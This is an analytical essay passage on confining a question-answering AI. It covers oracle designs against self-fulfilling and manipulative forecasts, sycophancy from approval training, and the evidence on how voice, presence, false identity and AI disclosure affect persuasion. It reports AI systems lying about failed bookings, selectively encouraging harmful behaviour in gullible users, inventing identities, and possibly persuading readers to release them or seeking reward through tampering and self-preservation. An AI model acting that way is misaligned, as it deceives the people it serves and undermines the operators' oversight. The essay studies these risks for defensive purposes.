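*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows a risk in the obvious way to train an answering system, which is to wait, see what happens and reward it for being right. In the paper's causal diagram, the answer affects the world because people read it, and the state of the world then determines whether the answer was correct and earns a reward. A system that maximises reward therefore benefits from influencing the world through its answers. In the paper's example, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt because of the prediction.

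A system penalised for inaccurate forecasts can have a large incentive to give forecasts that cause the outcome they predict. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has a 30% chance of going bankrupt if nobody hears a forecast. The system's penalty is the square of the gap between the probability it states and the outcome, counted as 1 for bankruptcy and 0 for survival. If it forecasts 30% and this leaves the chance unchanged, its expected penalty is 0.21. If it forecasts 95% and the resulting panic raises the true chance to 95%, its expected penalty is about 0.05. A system that chose its answers to minimise the penalty would announce 95%, and the forecast would be accurate. This is one reason why a record of correct answers does not reveal a system's motive.

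The diagram shows the incentives of a reward-maximising system, which are not yet motives because a trained system may never learn to act on them. If it did, it might act on them beyond single forecasts. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that a system maximising its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. More access would presumably help it do this, so a preference for being right could give it a reason to manipulate readers.

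Even a system with no such preference may have to choose between several correct answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. If the system says 10%, they hold back and 10% becomes correct, but if it says 90%, the money and effort that follow make 90% correct. Nothing in the question favours either number, so the rule the system uses to pick one decides the company's future. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to skew that rule towards outcomes it prefers.

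### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, one of the two designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke tested against their pessimistic assumptions, breaks the link between influence and reward. It works as follows:

1. A reader asks about something measurable, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The system gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
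3. Usually the operators shut the system down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
4. Occasionally they hide the answer from everyone. An automatic judge waits for the real price and rewards the system according to how close it came.

The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value and *o* is the system's answer. The scoring rule *S* could be −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. Since only hidden answers count, the system does best by giving the value it expects if nobody reads its answer. The system would get zero reward for using a message to persuade a reader to release it.

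Safety here depends on the system having no goal except this reward. If it had learned another goal from human writing, a reward of zero would not stop it from pursuing that goal through the answers people read. The automatic judge must also be impossible to manipulate.

The design is difficult to use. It can answer only questions that a machine can later settle. Someone who asks whether a medical treatment works must arrange a real test of it whenever the answer stays hidden. The operators then get no answer, and they must not put the same question to a second system, because the first could base its answer on how people would react to the second. The system also learns only from hidden answers, so if the operators hide one in a hundred, it learns nothing from the other ninety-nine.

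The system's answers can also be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its basic profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if people did. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. For a company with a basic profit of 6, the network learned to forecast 6, but the company made 7.8 when people saw that forecast. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, but the design never rewards the system for finding it.

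Heitzig considers this a basic flaw, since anyone reading the answer knows that the condition "nobody reads this" is false. He proposes that the system report a range of values set by a fixed mathematical rule, which leaves it no choice to make. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach. The company's range would then be 6 to 10.5. The founder's range might be too wide to be much use to her. The method also depends on the system honestly estimating how people would react to each possible answer, which is hard to guarantee if the operators doubt its honesty.

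### Restricting what the system can say

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the system's means of acting on any motive it has, without removing the motive. The system may only choose from the list of approved answers described earlier or write messages shorter than the designers' estimate of the shortest dangerous one. Its reward must depend on a single question, because otherwise it could spread a harmful message over several answers that are harmless individually.

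This makes long answers difficult. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough to distinguish 32 answers, and have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one system for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But if they cannot check the first half before reading the second, each system could supply half of a dangerous message. So the design works best for questions that divide into small parts people can check one at a time.

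It also does not prevent self-fulfilling answers, because people read every answer before the operators reward it. If the system names the share that will rise most this week, buyers may push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people have heard it.

They do suggest a way to ask about less measurable things, such as which research project to fund. The operators fund the system's choice and a random project from the same list, then reward the system according to how much better its choice did. They allow this judgment to be entirely subjective, which makes the design much more useful but also makes the system's reward depend on whether people like the results.

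### Learning to please

Developers commonly train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot may become more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flatters users and affirms their beliefs even when they are wrong.

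A model can flatter users without planning to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats approval training as a reweighting of the answers that a model already gives. Each answer's probability is multiplied by a weight that grows with its reward. If a model endorses a user's false belief half the time and corrects it the other half, and the endorsements have an average weight of 1.2 against 1.0 for the corrections, then after training the model endorses the belief 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) of the time, or about 55%. Stronger training can widen the gap. But approval training of this kind would not make a model start endorsing a belief it never endorsed, because multiplying a probability of zero by any weight leaves it at zero.

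An early experiment produced something closer to fraud. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model was supposed to book travel, but its booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another AI judged harmful, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

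In another test, only 2% of simulated users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the rest proper advice. Many of the descriptions hinted strongly at who was gullible, although the effect persisted without explicit hints. The experiment shows that ratings alone can produce selective manipulation, but not how often this happens with real people.

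Williams and colleagues also explain why a small group of regular readers could be a poor source of ratings. A model usually knows nothing about the paid strangers who rate its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. Regular readers reveal a lot about themselves through their questions, so a model trained on their ratings could learn their individual weaknesses. Operators could make this harder by using outside raters instead.

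Flattery has since caused trouble in widely used systems. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and users' well-being, recounts that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI account that attributed such a change to giving short-term preferences too much weight. *Position* also describes reports of conversations in which frightened users doubted their own strange beliefs while the chatbot kept affirming them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawsuits against OpenAI have followed cases that include a murder-suicide. These reports and lawsuits do not establish how common the harm is or how much of it the chatbot caused, but they suggest that a system can reinforce a dangerous belief without gaining anything from it.

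### Flattery without approval training

Yang and colleagues found evidence that operators could not avoid most flattery by training on something other than approval, which suggests that approval is not its main source. They measured flattery in three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Their three tests covered abandoning correct answers under pressure, agreeing with users' opinions, and excessive validation in personal advice.

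Before preference training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the flattery came from ordinary text and examples of how an assistant should respond.

This fits the account by Shapira and colleagues, in which approval can amplify only what is already there. But it does not rule out approval as a cause, because larger models wrote many of the example responses, and those models had learned from human preferences. Results from three small models may also not hold for the largest ones.

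Rewarding correct answers may not remove flattery. OLMo 3's last stage of training rewarded answers that a program could verify, but the model's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during that stage. This may be peculiar to OLMo 3, since the other model that went through such a stage barely changed. Even so, operators would still need to check for flattery in a system rewarded only for correct answers.

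### The adviser paid by applause

A system like this resembles an adviser whose pay depends on how much clients enjoy his advice. He may have no secret aim and may believe everything he says. Over the years he learns which warnings clients dislike, and gives fewer of them. Unlike a fraudster, who pushes people towards what he wants, he pushes them further in the direction they were already leaning.

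For confinement, a system that tells readers what they want to hear is less alarming than a con artist in one respect, because it would not encourage a reader who has no wish to connect it to a network. It might, however, strongly encourage a reader who already thinks the safety rules are excessive. The precautions that expose a fraudster also work less well here. A waiting period does not help much if the reader likes the answer just as much a week later. A colleague who shares his opinion may welcome the answer too, so a better reviewer would be someone who hopes it is wrong. *Institutional AI* (January 2026) warns that flattery passes the usual tests of helpfulness because agreeable answers look cooperative.

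The two comparisons could also merge. Bengio and colleagues (2025) discuss *reward tampering*, in which a system takes control of whatever provides its rewards. They cite a proof that, where tampering is possible, combining it with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward. A system rewarded for its readers' approval would then have a reason to seek control of that approval through its readers. But this applies to a system that pursues reward as a goal, and training can make a model a flatterer without giving it that goal.

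Operators would therefore need to know what a system is trying to achieve, and its behaviour is a poor guide to that. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse than the original models on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved their test scores but left much of the harmful behaviour intact. When the researchers let the models write out their reasoning, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Some of the reasoning openly considered manipulating people for their own benefit. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this did not settle whether the models intended to manipulate anyone.

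In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose getting around this difficulty by controlling what training rewards instead of trying to read the finished system's motives. If their design works, it would be a much stronger reason for trust than good behaviour. Until then, operators can only estimate the chance that a system has a motive to manipulate readers. If they are 95% sure that it has none, and a system with a motive would succeed nine times in ten, the chance of successful deliberate manipulation is still 4.5%. Reducing that figure requires either better evidence about the motive or readers who are harder to manipulate.

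## What voice, presence and a false identity add to fraud

The caller in the bank fraud had a live voice and a false name, and some fraudsters also turn up in person. An answering system has only its text, and its readers know whose text it is, which makes them harder to manipulate. Researchers have tried to measure how much physical presence, a voice and a false name each contribute to manipulation, mostly by studying small favours and harmless tricks instead of real fraud. Their results suggest that a fraudster needs a false name more than a voice or physical presence.

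### A body in the room

Refusing someone face to face is awkward because it can imply that you distrust them, and it feels bad to let them down. In Roghanizad and Bohns's *Ask in Person* (2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire without pay, either on campus or by email, using nearly identical scripts. An average of 7.15 of the ten strangers agreed on campus, compared with 0.21 by email, or about one in fifty.

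That gap exaggerates the power of presence, because strangers who never opened the email counted as refusals. A second experiment is closer to the case of someone who is already reading. The researchers asked people who had agreed to fill in a one-page questionnaire for a dollar to also correct a document for free. An average of 5.43 out of 7 agreed in person, compared with 2.43 by email. Asking in person was about twice as effective as emailing, down from 34 times in the first experiment. The email figure is shaky because it comes from only the 44 people who responded, out of 210 who received the message.

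Someone reading an answering system's reply is much more like those 44 people than like a stranger with a full inbox, because she has already opened the message and is working on it. The twofold gap is therefore the better guide to what the system loses by having no body, and it is not reassuring that 35% agreed by email. But correcting someone's grammar breaks no rule, and many of the same people would presumably have refused to hand over a password.

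Roghanizad and Bohns also asked people how they felt about the requester. Those who met him in person trusted him more than those who got an email (5.66 against 4.37 on the rating scale) and sympathised with him more (4.63 against 3.96). The two groups differed less in how uncomfortable they felt about refusing (3.35 against 2.98). People may not report embarrassment accurately, but these answers suggest that meeting the requester helped largely by making him seem genuine. If so, an answering system could make up for some of the trust it loses by not meeting people, because its readers already know what it is and may have their own reasons to trust it.

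Presence still seems to help when nobody doubts who is asking. Shine (2022), in *Workers are underestimating the power of in-person communication*, describes a later experiment by the same researchers in which 144 people asked friends to proofread half a page. About 80% of the friends agreed in person, 57% on a video call and 44% on an audio call. Reynolds (2022), in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, notes that the results do not show why the rates differed. Friends may find it harder to refuse someone in person, or they may feel warmer towards a person who is there.

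Before sending their emails, the students expected 5.53 of the ten strangers to agree, slightly more than the in-person group expected. Even in the second experiment, which counted only people who responded, the email group predicted 4.10 out of 7 and got 2.43. People seem to overrate their chances of persuading a stranger in writing, which is a reason to distrust the escape methods that Armstrong invites them to imagine. A superhuman system might judge its own chances better, but that would not make the methods work.

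People are also more likely to obey orders given in person. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Far fewer obeyed to the end when he left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Some told him they were raising the voltage but kept giving the weakest shock. He had the same standing as a scientist in both versions, but over the telephone he could not see what they were doing. An answering system cannot see what its readers do either, and has to rely on what they tell it.

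### A live voice

A telephone call lets the caller set the pace. *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers* (Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson) explains that people in a live conversation feel pressure to respond quickly, without the time to think that an email would give them. A voice also carries tone, which can make a caller sound friendly, frightened or official. Live contact and voice are separate advantages, since a text chat can be live without sound and a recording has sound without being live.

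LSE Business Review's *People are more likely to promise to help you if you ask* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment that helps separate the effects of voice and presence. A research assistant used the same script each time to ask students to promise to complete a short online survey within 24 hours. In person 88% promised, by phone 85%, and in a live text chat 78%. When the request came by email, 67% of students who received it in the laboratory promised, and 53% of those who received it at home. The researchers conclude that live exchange matters more than speech, possibly because people who must answer at once do so automatically.

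Many of the students then broke their promises. Of those who had promised by phone, 51% completed the survey, compared with 36% of those who had promised by chat or by email at home. Multiplying the promise rate by the completion rate gives the share of all students asked who completed the survey, which was about 43% by phone, 28% by chat and 19% by email at home. The differences in promise-keeping were not statistically significant, so the true gap between phone and chat may be smaller. People's tendency to break promises later also offers little protection if a reader can grant access during the conversation.

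On this evidence, a chat window is most of the way to being as effective as a telephone call at getting people to agree quickly. Operators could remove the live exchange by delivering answers in batches, perhaps the next morning. If readers behaved like these students, this change would lower agreement from 78% to between 53% and 67%. It would be useful alongside other precautions but weak on its own.

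The experiment with friends gives less support to the idea that live exchange makes the difference. Live audio calls succeeded 44% of the time and recorded audio messages 49%. Live video calls succeeded 57% of the time, compared with about 40% for recorded video messages. Each channel had only about 29 requesters, so the five-point difference in audio means little. In a follow-up experiment, calls did clearly better than email. Bohns puts their advantage at 86% in comments to Fast Company that appear in beSpacific's *Should I email, text, or call?* The follow-up doesn't show whether callers gained from their voices or from getting an immediate answer, since a call provides both.

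Sound and pictures seem to add little when the aim is to change opinions rather than win favours. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that people might persuade better by voice, on video or in person than in writing, but they cite recent large studies that temper this expectation. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text. Another found that attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

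These findings are compatible with the large effects on favours. Someone asked for a favour has to agree or refuse, and a voice or a face makes refusing harder. A listener has nothing to refuse when hearing an argument about immigration policy. If this explanation is right, confining the system to text weakens an open plea for network access much more than it weakens a technical argument for a flawed design, which the reader would judge in writing anyway.

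### A borrowed name

A false identity also supplies a reason for the request. It would be absurd for a stranger to ask an employee for the last four digits of her Social Security number, but routine for the payroll office to ask. If she believes the call is from payroll, she also assumes the caller has the office's authority, including its power to withhold her pay.

The largest experiment on these pages of fraud's repertoire is Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*.

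An automatic dialler rang the work telephones of 3,000 university staff, in ten groups of 300. A recorded message told a story and asked the listener to press 1, and a second message asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers did not store the digits. They counted people as possibly tricked if they entered any digits and did not later say they had found the call unconvincing. By that measure, the calls possibly tricked 111 people, or 3.7%, although most calls reached only an answering machine.

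The claimed identity made the clearest difference. Recorded calls that claimed to come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and used a Washington number tricked 3 out of 600 people, while those that claimed to come from an invented payroll office at the university tricked 39 out of 600. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of identity, because the payroll calls also came from a local number and told a different story. Many listeners also had reason to doubt the tax calls. According to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), most of those who received one and completed the survey already knew that the IRS would not call in this way.

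Other features mattered less, or the experiment was too small to show that they mattered. A recorded human voice tricked 6 people out of 300 and a synthetic one 2. Threats worked about as well as offers of money, tricking 23 people out of 600 compared with 19. Tu and colleagues stress the importance of faking the caller's number and name. Calls showing a toll-free number did trick more people than calls showing a Washington number, 12 compared with 2, but displaying the payroll office's name on the phone's screen raised the count only from 21 to 31 out of 300, which could be chance.

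This experiment matters to the lower-bound argument mainly because it involved so little skill. A recording cannot answer a question, notice hesitation or change its approach, yet the best version got digits from about one in ten of the people on its list with just a believable identity and a routine request. Such results don't show what greater conversational ability would achieve, and they don't apply to a system that cannot pose as the payroll office.

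All ten versions of the call lied about who was calling, so the experiment compares more and less believable lies and does not show how an honest caller would have done. Still, the near-total failure of the tax calls fits the second model of fraud described earlier, in which people who don't believe the caller's identity never reach the point where skill could help.

Harris and colleagues warned 186 volunteers, most of them students, that someone would try to deceive them by telephone within three months. Live callers then posed as campus officials and asked for one piece of private information, following one of 27 scripts. Some scripts asked for help with a problem, and others threatened to remove the student from her classes. Despite the warning, a large fraction of the volunteers fell for the calls.

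This is a reason not to rely on general alertness. The volunteers knew that a deception was coming but not which call it would be, so a call that claimed to come from a campus office still looked genuine. Readers of an answering system, by contrast, know which messages come from the machine, but not whether any of them is deceptive. They can therefore apply a fixed rule to everything the system writes, such as never acting on it without a second approval, whereas the volunteers could hardly have refused every telephone call for three months.

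A cloned voice can itself be the false identity. *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, a 2025 conference paper, tested calls that used a clone of a relative's or friend's voice and appeared to come from that person's number. It reports that the combination was highly persuasive, but 14 participants are too few to give a useful success rate. The participants thought such calls would work best as fake family emergencies. The only immediate defence they saw was a code word agreed in advance, which would let a family check who was calling without relying on the voice.

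### Why fraud in writing still makes money

Fraudsters increasingly write to their targets, even though requests in person do much better than email. Harris and colleagues cite Federal Trade Commission figures in which the telephone accounted for nearly 70% of frauds reported in 2017 and email for 9%. By 2025 text messages had overtaken calls, and social media accounted for the largest losses.

These totals are not success rates, because nobody knows how many messages fraudsters sent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caller reaches 100 people in a day and tricks two of them, while a program sends 100,000 text messages and tricks ten. The program has five times as many victims, although each message is 200 times less likely to work than a call. Written fraud can therefore cause large losses even if writing is a poor way to persuade any particular person. An answering system with a handful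 of readers cannot make up for a low success rate by reaching more people.

Contact figures also record how a fraudster first reached the victim, which may not be how he persuaded her. The woman in the bank fraud moved her savings because of what a man told her on the telephone, but her loss would be counted as one that began with a text message. Some of the losses that seem to show how well writing persuades people probably happened in conversations like hers.

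Even so, not all losses to written fraud can be explained away. Romance scams conducted by message are good evidence that a fraudster can take large sums without meeting the victim in person, and that writing can create trust as well as exploit it. Lacking a voice or face therefore does not make a text-only system safe.

Written frauds almost always use a false identity. The fraudster poses as a suitor, for example, or as a bank's security department. These frauds are evidence that a fraudster can do without voice and presence, but they leave open how much he could take if his victims knew who was writing.

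Some frauds don't need a false identity. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous investment fraud under his own name, deceiving his clients about what he was doing with their money. Knowing the source prevents frauds that depend on impersonation, which seem to be very common, but not those that depend on a respected adviser hiding what he is doing.

The compensation premise, that the system's advantages outweigh what it lacks, therefore looks plausible for voice and presence. Live chat did nearly as well as a telephone call at getting promises, and about a third of people who were already engaged agreed to a written request from a stranger. A more capable writer might close those gaps. The premise looks much weaker for impersonation, because a system that people know is a machine cannot pass as a payroll office, however well it writes.

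### What keeps the identity known

AI can use a false name. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in a test, AI agents with internet access had used false identities when dealing with the maintainer of a software project, who refused their code. The model that researchers secretly deployed on a debating forum also invented identities, and the cloned voices in the telephone experiment show that software can imitate a particular person. Readers of an answering system know that it is an AI only because its operators have made sure they do.

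A reader can tell from the screen she is looking at that the system wrote a text when the system's text appears in one place, nothing else appears there, and the system cannot send messages anywhere else. She does not need to believe anything the text says about its author. A label on each answer saying that an AI wrote it would be a much weaker safeguard if the system could also write without the label.

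Under these conditions, the evidence favours confinement. The system can apply less pressure than it could with a voice or a body, and it can make almost no use of impersonation. How much the operators benefit depends on what the system would otherwise have tried, and changes that look like ordinary improvements can remove the benefit.

Speech is the mildest of these additions. If the voice comes only from the system's own terminal, the reader still knows that the system is speaking, and the promise experiment suggests that speech adds only a little to live chat. Speech might make the reader feel more hurried, and it would leave a poorer record unless the operators transcribed everything. A telephone line would be far worse, because the person who answered would not know where the call came from. The system could then imitate a colleague, and the operators would need something like the families'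 code words to protect their own staff.

Letting the system write to outsiders would remove most of the protection. A supplier or programmer reading an email would not see the interface that identifies the system as a machine. The system could use whatever name suited the request, and it could approach many people, so a low success rate would no longer limit it. Even if the operators required honest signatures, they would have to check every message for compliance.

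The system could also impersonate staff. If engineers sometimes use the same screen to send notes to readers, it could write a note that looks like one of theirs, and the reader would be in the same position as a student who gets a call supposedly from the registrar. Staff can prevent this fairly easily by using a separate channel. It is harder to stop the system from making false claims about other people while being open about itself. For example, an answer could say that the safety board has already approved a test. The reader knows that the machine wrote this, but if she believes it, she will trust the board's authority just as the woman who moved her savings trusted the bank's. She should therefore ask the board whether it approved the test.

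Readers can unintentionally give the system a trusted human identity, which fraudsters work hard to fake. If a reader pastes an answer into an email and sends it under her own name, her colleagues may trust it because they trust her. No one has lied, but the colleagues don't know that the system wrote the answer. Operators could require readers to mark copied text and keep the mark when they pass it on. They would also need to decide whether the system may draft letters at all, since a letter that a reader signs and sends has the same effect as letting the system write to outsiders, apart from any checking the reader does first.

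## Whether knowing that a machine wrote the answer protects the reader

A reader who knows that a machine wrote an answer will not mistake it for a note from the payroll office. Many people hope that knowing this will also make her more sceptical of the answer's arguments. Lawmakers have acted on a similar hope, and since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

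*Source disclosure* means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. *Intent disclosure* means telling them what the AI is trying to get them to believe or do. Experiments suggest that intent disclosure protects people much more than source disclosure does. Readers of an answering system always have source disclosure, but the operators can't provide intent disclosure because they don't know what the system is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything.

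### Arguments that work under any name

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

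The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Support rose almost exactly as much among people who saw the AI label as among people who saw no label, even though 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The data make a difference of more than about two points in either direction unlikely. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Among older participants, support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of the machine, so a plainer label might have reduced the messages' effect more.

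Conversation could be different, because people react to a partner as well as to a text. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief they held with an AI that argued against it. Some people expected to talk to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. The declines did not differ significantly between the two groups.

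Not everyone in the expert group believed the disguise. Afterwards, 45% described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, quotes Boissin's caution that the source may still matter in other settings. Boissin's team plans to test an AI that participants are told is adversarial or untrustworthy. That test would be closer to confinement, where the operators distrust the system from the start.

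One experiment did find that people were persuaded much less when they knew they were talking to a machine. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They also rated the AI as less neutral.

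The gap may be somewhat too large, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left an unusually trusting group. But in a study of political misconceptions, *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) also found that people changed their beliefs more if they thought they were talking to a human expert, but not if they thought they were talking to ChatGPT. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from that of Boissin and colleagues because health matters to people personally and because the public may have grown warier of chatbots in the meantime.

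These comparisons between a known machine and a supposed human are the relevant ones for the lower-bound argument, because a fraudster passes as a trustworthy person and an answering system cannot. They suggest that an AI loses between none and about half of its persuasive effect when people know what it is. A false identity made a much larger difference in the telephone experiment, where calls claiming to come from a payroll office tricked 13 times as many people as calls claiming to come from a tax authority.

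The likely reason is that the payroll call contained no argument. Its request made sense only if it came from the payroll office, whereas a reader can judge an argument about college sports without knowing who wrote it. The value of a picture also depends on its source. A photograph is good evidence of an event only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made it removes most of its value as evidence. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

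An answering system can write a claim that a colleague has approved a test, or an argument that the test is safe. Knowing that a machine wrote the answer gives the reader good reason to check the claim, but it helps her much less with the argument.

### A label compared with a warning

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure in one experiment. Each of 1,500 UK adults had a short conversation with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot always had the same instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to tell the person that the goal was to persuade. Only the information on the participant's screen differed.

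| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (0 to 100 scale) | People who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| Source disclosure | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| Source and intent disclosure | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The source disclosure was hard to miss. It appeared on a card that stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds before people could continue, and again on a banner during the chat. Afterwards, 97.8% of the people in that group remembered it. It failed because people already knew the source. Between 98% and 99% of people in every group, including the group without a label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

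This explanation does not fit the written messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested. Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, so the label told many readers something new, yet it made no measurable difference. Labels therefore seem to fail both because people often already know the source and because, when they don't, a factual argument persuades them about as well after they learn it. Both reasons apply to an answering system.

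The intent disclosure was much more specific. It told people that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, quoted those instructions and listed its methods, such as presenting data and expert opinions. It also told them that the chatbot was not supposed to admit any of this. The average shift fell by about half, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

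*Persuasion knowledge* is psychologists' term for the ability to recognise an attempt to persuade and the methods behind it. On a scale of 1 to 7, people who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on this than those who saw only the label. They also scored 0.49 points higher on looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They did not protect themselves by leaving early either, since they wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure.

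Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the arguing after measuring people's opinions, so they cannot show that it caused the resistance. They also cannot tell whether people reacted mainly to the named position or to learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal. Only 79.1% of the group remembered the intent disclosure at the end. In an exploratory analysis, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points for people who became aware of the intent because of the disclosure, compared with 6.7 for the whole group.

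### When being a machine helps

If arguing back protects people, a machine that readers know is a machine could have an advantage over a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

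In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. By not arguing, they left their own position undefended. The topics were trivial, and people may defend a view more readily if they care about it. In the COVID-19 experiment, Ballot and colleagues found no clear difference between how much people argued with the AI and with the supposed human.

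Readers may be especially unlikely to argue with an answering system because they come to it for information. Someone who looks up a boiling point does not dispute the figure. If they treat an answer about network security the same way, they may not notice that it is an argument for something.

People may also lower their guard because they think a machine has no agenda. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read a message that opposed their own view on an issue such as vaccination. Everyone got the same message, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it were more receptive to the message, more willing to share it and look for further information, and less hostile towards the other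 side.

Participants considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. An answering system that did have an aim would benefit from that last belief. Disclosing its intent would directly contradict the belief. Tormala points out that the research does not depend on whether the information is accurate, so people might be equally receptive to false claims. But the experiments mainly measured how willing people were to hear an opposing argument, not whether they accepted it.

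Other studies found that people readily dismiss machines. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* carries the University of Michigan's account of a study of 482 US adults. Participants considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, made a choice, and then read an AI response that supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, but a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence. Those the AI challenged were more likely to see it as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions.

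*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,011 Americans. Participants rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from the opposing political side, both in how much they trusted the source and in whether they wanted to read the story. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally regard AI as neutral.

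The subject may explain part of the disagreement, since people can reasonably think that a machine knows a lot about vaccines and little about forgiveness. The Michigan participants also read a single response to a question with no right answer, whereas Boissin and colleagues had the AI respond to people's own reasons with evidence over two rounds. Readers of an answering system will mostly ask technical questions. They expect it to be competent on these and may already have seen it answer some correctly, so they have less reason to dismiss it than the Michigan participants did.

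The Michigan result would be worrying for confinement even if it applied fully, because people discounted the AI unevenly, accepting its support and ignoring its criticism. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* reports a related pattern: the less people trusted AI, the more their own stance on an issue influenced how biased they thought an AI fact-checker was. A reader who behaves this way is protected against a system that pushes her toward something she does not want to do, but not against the flattering adviser described earlier, who encourages what she already wanted to do. She may also dismiss an honest warning because it came from a machine.

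### A warning without a direction

Operators of an answering system cannot simply copy the intent disclosure that worked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had given the chatbot its instructions, so they could tell people what it would argue for and in which conversation. The operator of an answering system could say only that it might manipulate its readers, without knowing in which answer or towards what end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that intent disclosure can mislead if whoever runs the chatbot is dishonest about its purpose, but even an honest operator of an answering system may not know the purpose.

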